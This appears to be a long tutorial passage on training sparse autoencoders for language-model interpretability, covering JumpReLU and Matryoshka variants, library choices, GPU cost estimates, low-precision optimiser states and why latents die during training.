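$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \,\big|\, u_i = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i)$$

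where $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of $u_i$ at the threshold. The first term in the bracket is how much reconstruction would suffer if the latent stopped firing on borderline tokens, and λ is what the SAE would save. If the saving is larger, training raises the threshold. Since almost no token lands exactly on the threshold, the estimate uses all tokens within a small window around it, whose width is called the bandwidth. A narrow window catches few tokens and gives noisy estimates, while a wide one includes tokens that aren't really borderline.

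This works, but slowly. SAELens' developers advise training for 2 billion tokens or more with this "step" loss. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* describes runs in which L0 barely moved, and changing the coefficient seemed to do nothing, until at least a billion tokens in. A learner who trained for only the tutorial's 123 million tokens would probably think the code was broken.

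The alternative in that post's title comes from Anthropic's January 2025 update. It replaces the count with

$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh(4\, z_i \|d_i\|_2)$$

A latent that contributes 0.1 to the reconstruction adds a penalty of 0.38λ, one that contributes 0.5 adds 0.96λ, and anything above 1 adds about λ. The penalty therefore nearly counts strong activations but still has a slope for weak ones. Anthropic also lets the threshold's approximate gradient reach all the SAE's weights, and adds a small penalty on latents that don't fire. The post reports no earlier success with the step version on toy data, but says this version responded to its coefficient much as an L1 SAE does.

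That experience bears on the published comparison between JumpReLU and BatchTopK. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU on both models, but on Gemma 2 2B it degraded predictions less only at the lowest L0. They trained every SAE on 1 billion tokens, which may have been too few for JumpReLU with the step loss. In principle JumpReLU should do better, because BatchTopK applies the same threshold to every latent.

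Matryoshka SAEs address a different problem, feature absorption. *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives an example from a four-layer TinyStories model. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female names and words. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent often didn't fire on "Lily" and "Sue", because those names now had latents of their own. Firing both the general latent and the "Lily" latent would add two to L0. The SAE adds only one by including the "female" direction in the "Lily" latent's decoder direction and leaving the general latent off. Someone who looked only at the general latent would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat Lily as female.

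Matryoshka training penalizes this trick. The loss adds up several reconstruction errors, for example using the first 4,096 latents, the first 8,192 and all 16,384. If a general latent early in the list doesn't fire on "Lily" because a later latent covers it, the reconstructions that leave out the later latent get worse. In the TinyStories experiment, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a latent that correlated at 0.98 with the small SAE's female-words latent. In an ordinary SAE of the same size, the closest match fired only on variants of "she".

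Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly less accurately, often about as well as an ordinary SAE 0.4 times as wide, and took 1.5 times as long to train. The benefits seem to hold on Gemma 2 2B. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarises benchmark results in which Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than other kinds and still reconstructed competitively. SAELens' developers warn against making the smallest group of latents very narrow, because that encourages feature hedging, in which one latent blends several correlated features.

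SAELens' current documentation labels the architectures as follows:

| Architecture | The learner sets | Label | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | L1 coefficient | legacy, but a good starting point | shrinkage |
| Gated | L1 coefficient | legacy | L0 only adjustable indirectly |
| TopK | $k$ | legacy | same L0 for every token |
| BatchTopK | $k$ | state of the art, easy to train | one threshold for all latents |
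| JumpReLU | L0 coefficient, bandwidth, starting threshold | state of the art, harder to train | slow with the step loss |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | $k$ and the nested widths | state of the art, takes some understanding | slower, more settings |

BatchTopK is the sensible default if you just want a good SAE. It remains in use; for example, *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it for every SAE.

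### Copying the original method or using a better one

A replication may still need a legacy architecture. If the claim being tested is about the method, such as that an L1 SAE of a certain width recovers a certain share of the loss, the learner has to use an L1 SAE despite its shrinkage. If the claim is about the language model, such as that it has a feature for Arabic script, a better architecture gives a fairer test because the SAE is less likely to be the cause of a failure. For matching a reference SAE latent by latent, the safest choice is the same architecture as the reference.

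SAELens' "standard" SAE differs slightly from the one in Anthropic's original 2023 experiment. In that experiment, every decoder column had length 1, and the training code periodically reset dead latents. The April 2024 recipe dropped both practices, and Anthropic thought the change to the decoder columns was the recipe's most important improvement. At large widths, the old setup often produced many dead or nearly identical latents. So a learner who reproduces the 2023 experiment in SAELens and gets fewer dead latents hasn't necessarily contradicted the original results.

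Settings from older versions can also have a different effect. SAELens saves each SAE's configuration in `cfg.json`, and its developers suggest copying values from published SAEs. But SAELens version 6 removed several options, including one that normalised the squared error, and now always weights the L1 penalty by the decoder's length. An L1 coefficient from an older file may therefore need retuning, even if SAELens accepts it without an error.

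Learners with time for two runs can train the L1 version first, measure its L0, and then train a BatchTopK SAE on the same data with $k$ set to that number. The order matters because $k$ can be set exactly, while hitting a target L0 with an L1 coefficient takes trial and error. Any difference in reconstruction then comes from the architecture or the seed, not from one SAE using more latents than the other.

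### Other libraries

*Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* describes a leaner library from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. The library can start training on a Hugging Face model with a one-line command, spread the work over several graphics cards and pick a learning rate from the SAE's width. It uses TopK and has no L1 option, so it can't reproduce the 2023 method. It computes activations during training and never stores them on disk, which saves space but makes repeated runs slower. SAELens also stores no activations unless asked to, and the tutorial run doesn't store them, although EleutherAI presents this as a difference between the two libraries.

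*dictionary_learning*, by Marks, Karvonen and Mueller, has the closest match to the original method. Its standard trainer keeps the decoder columns at length 1 and can reset dead latents by Anthropic's 2023 procedure. Each architecture has its own trainer, which makes the code easy to read and modify. A script evaluates the results on SAEBench.

L1 coefficients don't transfer directly between the libraries. The optional normalisation in *dictionary_learning* scales activations to a length of about 1, while SAELens scales them to √n, where n is the number of dimensions. With 1,024 dimensions, an L1 coefficient of 5 in SAELens corresponds to about 5/32, or 0.16, in *dictionary_learning*.

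SAELens is probably the best choice for a first job, mainly because it has the most tutorials and can load many published SAEs for comparison. It changes quickly, though, so learners should record the exact version they used. SAELens' *Releases* (2025) reports that the developers added Matryoshka training on 13 October 2025 and changed the implementation on 18 October to match the one in *dictionary_learning*, so two people who followed the same instructions a week apart could have trained different SAEs.

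### Checks before a long run

The learner can run a quick test by **overfitting one small batch**. SAELens' trainer accepts any source of activation vectors, so the learner can feed it the same 256 vectors at every step. With the L1 coefficient at zero and a higher learning rate, such as 0.001, an SAE with 16,384 latents should be able to memorise them, and explained variance should climb close to 1. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the SAE, the loss or the optimiser. The test can't detect a fault in the data, because an SAE can memorise the wrong vectors just as well.

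**The shape and scale of the activations are worth checking.** A batch in the tutorial should have 4,096 rows and 1,024 columns, and after normalisation the rows should have an average length of about 32. A wrong hook name could still give the right shape, because the residual stream in this model also has 1,024 dimensions. One way to confirm the hook point is to take the residual stream just after the MLP adds to it and subtract the residual stream just before. The difference should equal the vectors at `hook_mlp_out`.

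The longest vectors are worth checking as well as the average. Goodfire notes that in Gemma 2 2B the activations at the start of a sequence are far larger than usual. If the first token in a 256-token passage had a vector 100 times as long as each of the others, it would account for about 98% of the passage's total squared length. An SAE could then get an excellent explained variance by reconstructing that one token well, even if it reconstructed the other 255 badly.

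Reading the documentation isn't enough to confirm that every setting reaches the code. SAELens' training page first describes `train_batch_size_tokens` as a number of tokens, but later gives the batch size as that number times the context length, which would be over a million tokens. The tutorial's arithmetic fits the first description, and printing the shape of one batch shows which is correct.

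Automatic tests are better still. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), which trains a BatchTopK SAE on a model that designs molecules, includes tests that the average L0 in a batch equals $k$ and that every decoder column has length 1. The second test would be wrong for SAELens' standard SAE, whose columns can have any length. For an L1 SAE, the learner can multiply the L1 coefficient, λ, by ten and check that L0 falls. This test needs to run past the warm-up, because λ has reached only 0.33 at step 100 of the tutorial run.

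The learner can rehearse the whole job with a run of 1,000 steps, which is long enough to include an evaluation because the tutorial schedules one every 600 steps. The learner should shorten the run by changing `total_training_steps`, since the tutorial calculates the warm-up and decay from it. Changing only `training_tokens` would leave the warm-up at 1,500 steps, so λ would still be climbing when the run ended.

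The rehearsal should finish by loading the saved SAE and measuring it again on the same text. L0 and explained variance should be close to their values at the end of training. This check matters most for BatchTopK, because the saved SAE selects latents by a threshold, whereas the training code selected them by rank. In the sample code in *Training SAEs* (Stevens, 2025), a threshold left at its initial value of zero turns the SAE into a plain ReLU SAE, which could activate many more than $k$ latents without any error message.

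Reading a latent's strongest examples requires the text around each token, but the training pipeline discards it. Before shuffling, a row's number in the flattened table is enough to find its passage and position. With 256-token passages and counting from zero, row 1,000 is token 232 of passage 3, since 3 × 256 + 232 = 1,000. After shuffling, the row number no longer identifies the token's source. The simplest solution is to leave the training code alone and later run the finished SAE over a fixed set of passages in order, saving the passage number and position with each activation. Learners who write their own buffer can instead shuffle a list of passage numbers and positions in the same order as the vectors.

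## Estimating compute, memory and storage

Each SAE in Joseph Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* has 24,576 latents and was trained on 300 million tokens. At late November 2026 prices, repeating one of these training runs on a rented graphics card (GPU) costs roughly $2 to $6. Storing all of the run's activations for a month would cost about $65, so it is worth estimating both costs before choosing a setup.

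### The formulas

The budget depends on the number of training tokens $T$, the number of dimensions at the hook point $n$, the SAE's width $m$, and the bytes per stored number $b$ (4 for 32-bit numbers, 2 for 16-bit).

| Quantity | Formula | One SAE on GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Stored activations | $T \times n \times b$ | 922 GB at 32 bits, 461 GB at 16 bits |
| Buffer of 500,000 activation vectors | $500{,}000 \times n \times b$ | 1.5 GB at 32 bits |
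| SAE parameters | $P \approx 2 \times n \times m$ | 37.7 million |
| Weights, gradients and optimiser state | $16 \times P$ bytes | 0.6 GB |
| SAE training | $6 \times P \times T$ operations | 6.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Language model's forward pass | $2 \times P_{\text{LM}} \times T$ operations | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ |

Training with Adam takes 16 bytes per parameter to store four 32-bit numbers: the weight, its gradient and Adam's two running averages. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the same accounting for image models.

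A forward pass takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, and the backward pass takes about twice as much, which gives the factor of 6. The language model only runs forwards, so its factor is 2. $P_{\text{LM}}$ counts the parameters in the layers up to the hook point. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of about 7.1 million parameters each, so $P_{\text{LM}}$ is about 57 million for the residual stream after the eighth layer. Running the model all the way to its next-token predictions raises the language model's compute to 7.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, more than the SAE takes.

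The 0.6 GB doesn't include the intermediate results of each training step, which often take more memory than the parameters. A batch of 4,096 tokens produces 4,096 × 24,576 latent activations. One 32-bit copy of these takes 0.4 GB, and training holds several copies at once. With GPT-2 small and the buffer on the same card, the total is probably around 6 GB, which fits on a 16 GB card.

### From operations to hours and dollars

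In early 2024, Bloom trained an SAE with about 50,000 latents on 1 billion tokens in 20 hours, and put the cost at about $10 on an A6000 card. A week later, training about 25,000 latents on 300 million tokens took 3 hours. The second run had half the width and 30% of the tokens, so by the formula it needed 6.7 times fewer operations for the SAE. This is enough to explain the saving in time, which was also a factor of 6.7. Bloom first attributed much of the saving to a technique for reviving dead latents, but then found a bug that had stopped the technique from working properly.

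Operation counts predict run time less reliably across different models. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports about 13 minutes per run of 50 million tokens on an H100 for both Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, although at a width of 16,384 the Gemma run needs roughly nine times as many operations. This is partly because Gemma ran in 16-bit precision and Pythia in 32-bit, but the Pythia runs probably also spent much of their time on something other than arithmetic.

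The speed of a short rehearsal run is therefore the best predictor of how long the full run will take. Bloom's 3-hour job processed about 28,000 tokens per second. If a rehearsal processes only 5,000 per second, the same job will take almost 17 hours, and a bottleneck is worth looking for before starting it. One possible cause is tokenizing text during the run instead of using a pre-tokenized dataset.

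GPU prices vary a lot between providers and have been changing within weeks. The table compares hourly rates from Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* with Massed Compute's rates for 8 October, as listed in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026).

| Card | Memory | Runpod, early November 2026 | Runpod, late November 2026 | Massed Compute, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 48 GB | $0.59 | $0.69 | not listed |
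| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | $0.89 | $0.89 | not listed |
| A100 PCIe | 80 GB | $1.79 | $2.09 | $1.35 |
| H100 PCIe | 80 GB | $2.89 | $2.89 | $2.73 |

At $0.69 an hour, Bloom's 3-hour job would cost about $2.10 and the 20-hour one about $14. The same card was cheaper in early 2024, when Bloom's figures imply a price of about $0.50 an hour. Scaled up to 300 million tokens, the Aligned Training runs would take about 80 minutes on an H100 and cost $3.80 at the PCIe card's price. For a job this small, the older card is slower but cheaper. The faster SXM version of the H100 costs $4.39 an hour, which accounts for the upper end of the $2 to $6 range.

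Training SAEs on larger models costs more, but still not much. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) reports SAE training times on an A100 of 2.1 hours for GPT-2 Large, 4.8 for Pythia-1B and 8.2 for Gemma 2 2B. At Runpod's late-November price, the Gemma 2 2B run would cost about $17.

The budget should list evaluation separately. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), training a Matryoshka SAE on 300 million tokens took about 3 hours on an H100, while four of SAEBench's tests took 20 to 40 minutes each. Running all four on an H100 would cost $4 to $8, more than training the GPT-2 small SAE on an A6000.

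Training on fewer tokens is the simplest way to save money. For smaller models, tens of millions of tokens can be enough for a useful SAE, according to Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale*. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs on Gemma 2 2B recovered 99.5% of the loss when trained on 5 million randomly chosen tokens, compared with 99.7% on 500 million. But those SAEs used more than 1,700 latents per token, which makes good reconstruction easy, and the paper's subtitle is "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility". A run on 5 million tokens is a good way to test a pipeline, but a poor basis for deciding whether a published latent replicates.

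### Streaming or caching

A streaming run, like the tutorial's, keeps only a buffer of activations. Bloom's buffer held about 500,000 vectors. Alternatively, SAELens can run the language model once, cache the activations on disk and train any number of SAEs from the files.

A cache removes the cost of rerunning the language model but leaves the cost of training each SAE. Write $C_{\text{LM}}$ and $C_{\text{SAE}}$ for the operations that each needs per token. For $R$ runs on the same $T$ tokens,

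$$\frac{\text{streaming}}{\text{caching}} = \frac{R\,T\,(C_{\text{LM}} + C_{\text{SAE}})}{T\,C_{\text{LM}} + R\,T\,C_{\text{SAE}}}$$

With one run the ratio is 1, so a cache saves no compute. With many runs it approaches $1 + C_{\text{LM}}/C_{\text{SAE}}$. This limit is about 1.5 for the GPT-2 small example and about 5.4 for a 16,384-latent SAE halfway through Gemma 2 2B, because that language model is much larger than the SAE.

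So caching saves money when someone trains many SAEs on one layer of a fairly large model, as in a sweep over settings. It rarely does on GPT-2 small. If the language model takes up a third of a 3-hour run, each cached run saves about an hour, or $0.69. Runpod charges $0.07 per gigabyte per month for network storage, so even the 16-bit cache costs $32 a month and needs 47 runs in that month to pay for itself. SAELens stores activations in 32 bits by default, as *How Small Can We Go?* (2026) notes, so the storage cost doubles unless the learner changes the number format. The cost also rises with each layer cached, and all 12 layers of GPT-2 small would take 11 TB at 32 bits.

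The cache doesn't have to hold every token, though. Koriagin and colleagues trained SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B for a fixed number of steps, varying how many distinct activations they stored. With about 32,000 latents and a total budget of 640 million tokens, replaying 40 million activations 16 times brought explained variance within 0.005 of the best result. With a budget of 128 million, 16 million activations were enough. If GPT-2 small behaves similarly, 40 million should be plenty for the example run. Storing them at 16 bits takes 61 GB and costs $4.30 a month, which the savings from six or seven runs would cover.

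Replay risks losing rare features. A feature that appears on one token in 10 million would appear about 30 times in 300 million tokens but only about four times in 40 million, and replaying those tokens adds no new examples. Losing such features would hardly change explained variance. Koriagin and colleagues ran each configuration in their main experiment only once, so small differences between buffer sizes could be noise.

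The 2024 post *training a sparse autoencoder in less than 30 minutes* describes training an SAE with 24,576 latents on 300 million GPT-2 small activations in 26 minutes, much faster than these estimates suggest. The run used a machine with a 16 GB GPU and read the activations from a cache in Amazon's S3 storage service. The 26 minutes exclude the time to generate the activations. The speed also depends on a different architecture, the Switch SAE, which divides its latents into groups (32 here) and uses only one group for each token.

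An ordinary TopK SAE on the same machine processed 17,500 tokens per second, so the job would take almost 5 hours. Bloom's run took 3 hours without a cache, presumably on a stronger card. Most of the speed in the post therefore came from the Switch SAE. The cache mattered because a Switch SAE trains fast enough for the language model to become the bottleneck.

Fast training from a cache also needs fast storage. In the post, standard S3 tools never sustained more than 250 MB per second, so reading 922 GB would take about an hour. Custom code that made many requests in parallel exceeded 1,000 MB per second.

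A third option is to stream the activations once and train several SAEs on each batch. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports training 30 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, with about 500 million tokens per run, in 17 hours on two A800 cards. That is just over one GPU-hour per SAE, which suggests many of them shared the same forward passes. This approach gives most of the benefit of a cache without using disk space, but the learner has to choose all the settings before seeing any results.

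### Saving memory with lower precision

Low precision saves hardly any memory on a small SAE. Storing Adam's running averages in 8 bits instead of 32 frees 6 bytes per parameter, or 0.2 GB in the GPT-2 small example. However, SAELens' `autocast` option does much of the arithmetic in 16 bits while keeping the stored weights at 32, and its developers say this speeds up training dramatically on most modern Nvidia cards.

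Memory becomes a limit at much larger widths. An SAE with 1,048,576 latents on Gemma 2 2B has 4.8 billion parameters, so by the 16-byte rule it needs 77 GB of an 80 GB card's memory before any intermediate results. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a web article Goodfire published in 2026, chanind-goodfire looked for ways to make such SAEs fit.

The study compared eleven combinations of precision for the weights, the matrix multiplications and Adam's running averages. The main SAEs had 32,768 latents and trained on 500 million tokens from one layer of Gemma 2 2B or Qwen2.5-3B. The study measured memory and speed separately, on wider SAEs. At 262,144 latents, training in full precision needed 49.6 GiB. Using 16-bit weights and 8-bit averages cut this to 22.5 GiB and made each step 1.4 times as fast. The 16-byte rule gives only 18 GiB for full precision, so intermediate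 results took up most of the memory.

The saving caused no clear loss of quality on a standard benchmark. Across 113 classification tasks, 8-bit averages lowered the mean score on Gemma by 0.0027, less than the 0.0056 variation between full-precision runs that differed only in their seed. A test of whether researchers could change the model's behaviour through the SAE's latents also found no clear difference.

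The damage appeared on tokens with unusually large activations. The first token in a Gemma sequence, for example, has an activation vector with about 14 times the norm of an ordinary token's. The researchers excluded these tokens from training, then measured how well each SAE reconstructed them.

| Weights | Adam's running averages | Error on first tokens, relative to full precision |
|---|---|---|
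| 32-bit | 32-bit | 1.0 |
| 16-bit | 32-bit | 1.0 |
| 16-bit | 16-bit | 1.2 |
| 16-bit | 8-bit integer | 23.5 |
| 16-bit | 8-bit integer, stochastic rounding | 2.1 |
| 16-bit | 8-bit floating point | 65.7 |
| 16-bit | 4-bit integer | 24.4 |

These tokens make up a fraction of a percent of the text, so the problem didn't show up in the benchmark's averages. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the problem, because all eleven combinations came close to full precision on another group of excluded tokens, which had smaller activations than usual.

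The result is a reason for caution when using an SAE on inputs excluded from its training. It matters less for someone who also drops the first token when using the SAE. On ordinary tokens, the 8-bit version explained 80.6% of the variance, compared with 81.5% at full precision. The study doesn't show what would happen if training included the large activations.

A simplified example shows why rounding can do so much harm. At each step, one of Adam's averages keeps 99.9% of its old value and adds 0.1% of the new squared gradient. Suppose the stored value is 100, the format allows only whole numbers, and the gradient falls to zero and stays there. The average should drop to 99.9 on the first step, but rounding to the nearest whole number returns it to 100 at every step. Adam makes smaller adjustments when this average is large, so a value stuck too high slows learning.

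*Clean* (2026) defines stochastic rounding for this purpose. It rounds up or down at random, turning 99.9 into 100 with 90% probability and into 99 with 10% probability, so the result is right on average. In the Goodfire study, stochastic rounding needed no extra memory and made each step about 1.6% slower.

Stochastic rounding didn't fix JumpReLU SAEs. With otherwise identical settings, L0 ended at 17 with full-precision averages, 70 with 8-bit averages, and 86 with both 8-bit averages and stochastic rounding. The problem didn't show up in the training loss. The 8-bit averages had made the updates to the thresholds about 13 times smaller. Keeping full-precision averages for the thresholds alone brought L0 most of the way back to its full-precision value, although chanind-goodfire tested this with only one seed and a shorter run.

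Four-bit averages lowered benchmark scores on both models. At a million latents, they also needed more memory than 8-bit ones, because the library expanded every 4-bit average to 32 bits at each update. *Rounding in Preconditioner Space* (2026) describes a better 4-bit method for training language models but doesn't test it on SAEs.

A learner who lowers the precision should also check that peak memory falls. In Goodfire's first attempt, all eleven combinations ran out of memory at the same width. A few small quantities, such as a bias, had stayed in 32 bits, and combining them with the largest table of activations converted the whole table to 32 bits. Fixing this cut peak memory from 42.7 to 22.5 GiB.

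## Diagnosing latents that never fire and latents that fire almost always

A latent that never fires takes up as much memory as one that fires every few tokens. A histogram of firing frequencies shows how many latents are in use, which L0 and explained variance don't. Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* describes this histogram as one of the most important things to get right when tuning.

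### Reading the histogram

To draw the histogram, the learner runs the SAE over a large sample of text and records each latent's firing frequency. The frequencies span several orders of magnitude, so the horizontal axis shows their base-10 logarithm. A latent that fires on 1 token in 1,000 sits at −3. Zero has no logarithm, so the code adds a tiny constant to every frequency. If the constant is 10⁻¹⁰, the latents that never fired form a spike at −10.

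Bloom expects most latents in a healthy SAE to fall above −5 or −4 and below −3, although the range depends on the model and the width. A large spike at the far left usually means the L1 penalty is too strong. Bloom counts latents above −2 as dense, while other researchers use a cut-off of −1. Some SAEs also have a separate hump of latents that fire extremely rarely.

The latents on the right of the histogram account for much of the L0. If all 24,576 latents in Bloom's layer-8 SAE fired on 1 token in 1,000, its L0 would be about 25. Its L0 was 65, so latents that fire more often than 1 token in 1,000 must contribute at least 40. Ten extra latents that each fire on half of all tokens would add 5 to the L0 but hardly change the histogram.

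A learner should compare histograms from the same layer, because the share of live latents varies between layers. In Bloom's SAEs, about 80% of latents were alive in layers 0 to 2, and 100% from layer 6 onwards. One likely reason is that activation vectors get longer in later layers but every layer had the same L1 coefficient, so the penalty was effectively strongest in the early layers. Finding 20% of latents dead in a repeat of the layer-0 run therefore matches the reference SAE.

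### How many tokens to count

A small sample makes rare latents look dead. A latent that fires on a fraction $f$ of tokens stays silent throughout a sample of $N$ independent tokens with probability

$$(1-f)^N \approx e^{-fN}$$

A latent that fires on 1 token in 10,000 has about a 44% chance of never firing in a sample of 8,192 tokens. That was the batch size in Anthropic's 2023 experiment, so a single batch is very weak evidence about which latents are dead. With 100,000 tokens, the probability falls to 0.005%. If a latent never fires on $N$ tokens, its frequency is probably below $3/N$, since a latent at that frequency would be silent only 5% of the time.

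Real tokens aren't independent, though. Suppose a latent fires on 1 token in 10,000 overall, but only in DNA sequences, where it fires 50 times per passage. Such a passage appears about once every 500,000 tokens, so a sample of 100,000 tokens misses the latent about 82% of the time. It is therefore better to sample short passages from many documents than long passages from a few.

Published definitions of a "dead" latent use token windows that differ by a factor of 100. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it hasn't fired in 10 million tokens, and so does *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026). A study of activation outliers discussed below uses a window of 100,000 tokens. A latent that fires on 1 token in 100,000 would almost certainly count as alive under the first definition but would have a 37% chance of counting as dead under the second. Chanin and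 Garriga-Alonso found that some latents their evaluation counted as dead still fired occasionally.

The left side of the histogram is also noisy. In a sample of a million tokens, latents that fired once, twice and three times sit at −6, −5.7 and −5.5, and no values are possible between them. These gaps come from counting whole tokens and disappear in a larger sample.

### Why dead latents stay dead

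Write $u_i$ for latent $i$'s value before the ReLU, $w_i$ for its encoder vector and $r = x - \hat{x}$ for the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If the decoder direction $d_i$ has length 1, then on a token where the latent fires,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = \lambda - 2\,d_i \cdot r, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i} = -2\,z_i\,r$$

where the second expression covers only the reconstruction error. The encoder's gradient is the first expression multiplied by the encoder's input. On a token where $u_i$ is negative, $z_i$ is zero and the ReLU has a slope of zero, so neither the encoder vector nor the decoder direction gets any gradient. The L1 penalty doesn't help, because it is already at its minimum. A latent that is silent on every token therefore gets no signal that would change its own weights.

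The first expression also shows how a latent dies. Training reduces its activation whenever $\lambda$ is larger than $2\,d_i \cdot r$. Suppose $\lambda$ is 5, the activations have 1,024 dimensions, and $r$ has a length of 20. The dot product of a random decoder direction with $r$ is typically about $20/\sqrt{1024}$, or 0.6, but the latent needs 2.5 to offset the penalty. Unless its decoder direction improves quickly, the penalty shrinks its activation until it stops firing.

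Adam can silence a latent again soon after it starts to recover, because the first updates are too large. While a latent is silent, Adam's running average of its squared gradients decays towards zero. With decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, which Anthropic uses, the first update after a long silence is about three times the learning rate. If no more gradients arrive, the updates that follow bring the total to about 32 times the learning rate. One remedy is SparseAdam, which updates its averages only for latents with nonzero gradients.

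A dead latent can still revive if something outside it changes. If the encoder subtracts the decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ from its input, a change in that shared bias shifts every latent's $u_i$. In a TopK SAE, a latent whose positive values never reach the top $k$ can also revive if the values ranked above its own fall.

Anthropic's April 2024 recipe removes the first route because its encoder does not subtract $b_{\text{dec}}$ from the activations. If $u_i$ is negative on all the data, the main loss then cannot revive the latent. The SAELens tutorial enables the subtraction with `apply_b_dec_to_input`.

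### Latents that are dead before training starts

The same settings can leave almost no latents dead on one model and most of them dead on another. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) found close to 0% dead on GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. They trace much of this difference to the average activation vector.

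Suppose one dimension of the activations is always close to 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If a latent's encoder weight on the large dimension is 0.01, that dimension adds about 10 to $u_i$ on every token, and the latent always fires. If the weight is −0.01, the dimension subtracts about 10, and the latent never fires. The initial weights are random, so in this example chance determines whether each latent always fires or never fires before training starts.

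In general, with the biases at zero, $u_i$ splits into a constant shift and a signal that depends on the token. Write $\mu$ for the mean activation vector and $\sigma$ for the vector of standard deviations, one per dimension:

$$u_i = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{signal}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

If $w_i$ is a random vector of length 1 in $n$ dimensions, the shift varies between latents with a standard deviation of about $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{n}$. The signal varies between tokens with a standard deviation of about $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{n}$. Over 100,000 tokens, the largest signal is about 4.26 standard deviations above zero, because a normal variable exceeds that level once in 100,000 draws. A latent is therefore dead if its shift is below $-4.26\,\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{n}$. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shifts gives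 the share of latents that start out dead:

$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad C \approx 4.26$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The number of dimensions cancels out.

In a TopK SAE, a latent must also rank among the $k$ highest on at least one token, which adds a constant inside $\Phi$. This constant is 2.42 when 64 of 8,192 latents are active.

| γ | Dead at the start, ReLU | Dead at the start, TopK |
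|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0.001% | approximation unreliable |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| very large | 50% | 99.2% |

Simon and colleagues first tested the prediction on artificial activations, where they could set γ directly. The share of dead latents always rose with γ. They then measured untrained SAEs on 454 combinations of model and layer. The rank correlation between γ and the share of dead latents (1 would mean an identical ordering) was 0.82 for the ReLU condition and 0.89 for TopK.

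A rank correlation tests the ordering but not the percentages, and on some layers of protein models the ReLU formula overestimated the share of dead latents by 5 to 15 percentage points. Those layers have occasional signals of 8 or 9 standard deviations, which are large enough to activate latents that the formula counts as dead.

Only 87 of the 454 combinations come from language models, the largest of which were Pythia-410M and ModernBERT-Large. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs with no dead latents on every language model for which they ran full training. A high γ is therefore unlikely to explain dead latents in GPT-2 or a small Pythia model. Measuring γ on a new model is still worthwhile because it needs only a sample of activations. The activation vectors should first be scaled to the same length, since variation in length inflates $\|\sigma\|$ and hides the problem.

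### Why the bias often learns the mean too slowly

Anthropic's newer recipes start the decoder bias at zero and learn it during training. This could solve the problem if the encoder subtracts the bias, because a bias equal to $\mu$ would cancel the shift. It works well enough when γ is small. On artificial data with γ at 5 or below, Simon and colleagues found that the bias reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps. After 2 million steps, it had reached only about 90% at a γ of about 20, and 50–70% at 30 or above, where 75–90% of latents were still dead.

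The settings in the SAELens tutorial show why the bias changes slowly. Adam changes a parameter by about the learning rate at each step when the gradient keeps pointing the same way. The tutorial uses a learning rate of 0.00005 for 30,000 steps and decays it over the last 6,000, so a bias entry can move by only about 1.35. If one dimension had a mean of 20 after normalisation, the bias would reach only about 7% of that mean. An encoder weight on that dimension needs to change by only 0.05 to move $u_i$ by 1, because the weight is multiplied by an input of about 20.

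The live latents therefore learn to reconstruct the mean first, which leaves little error to move the bias. When Simon and colleagues froze all the other weights at γ = 20, the bias reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps. When all the weights trained together, it reached about 87% in a million steps.

Setting $b_{\text{dec}}$ to the centre of the activations before training avoids the delay. On ESM3, a protein model, an SAE trained on a middle layer with a γ of about 8 ended with around 75% of its latents dead under ordinary training and about 25% with AuxK, the standard auxiliary loss for reviving latents. With centring, the share stayed near zero. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents also captured more of the 187 known biological concepts than an uncentred one with 8,192 latents (100 compared with 73).

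The arithmetic mean is sometimes a poor choice of centre. If the first vector in a 256-token passage is 100 times as long as the others and always points the same way, it moves the mean by 39% of an ordinary vector's length. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, barely moves. On one layer of ModernBERT, 55% of latents started out dead without centring, 89% with the arithmetic mean and none with the geometric median. Simon and colleagues estimate the median from 500 tokens, which takes almost no compute.

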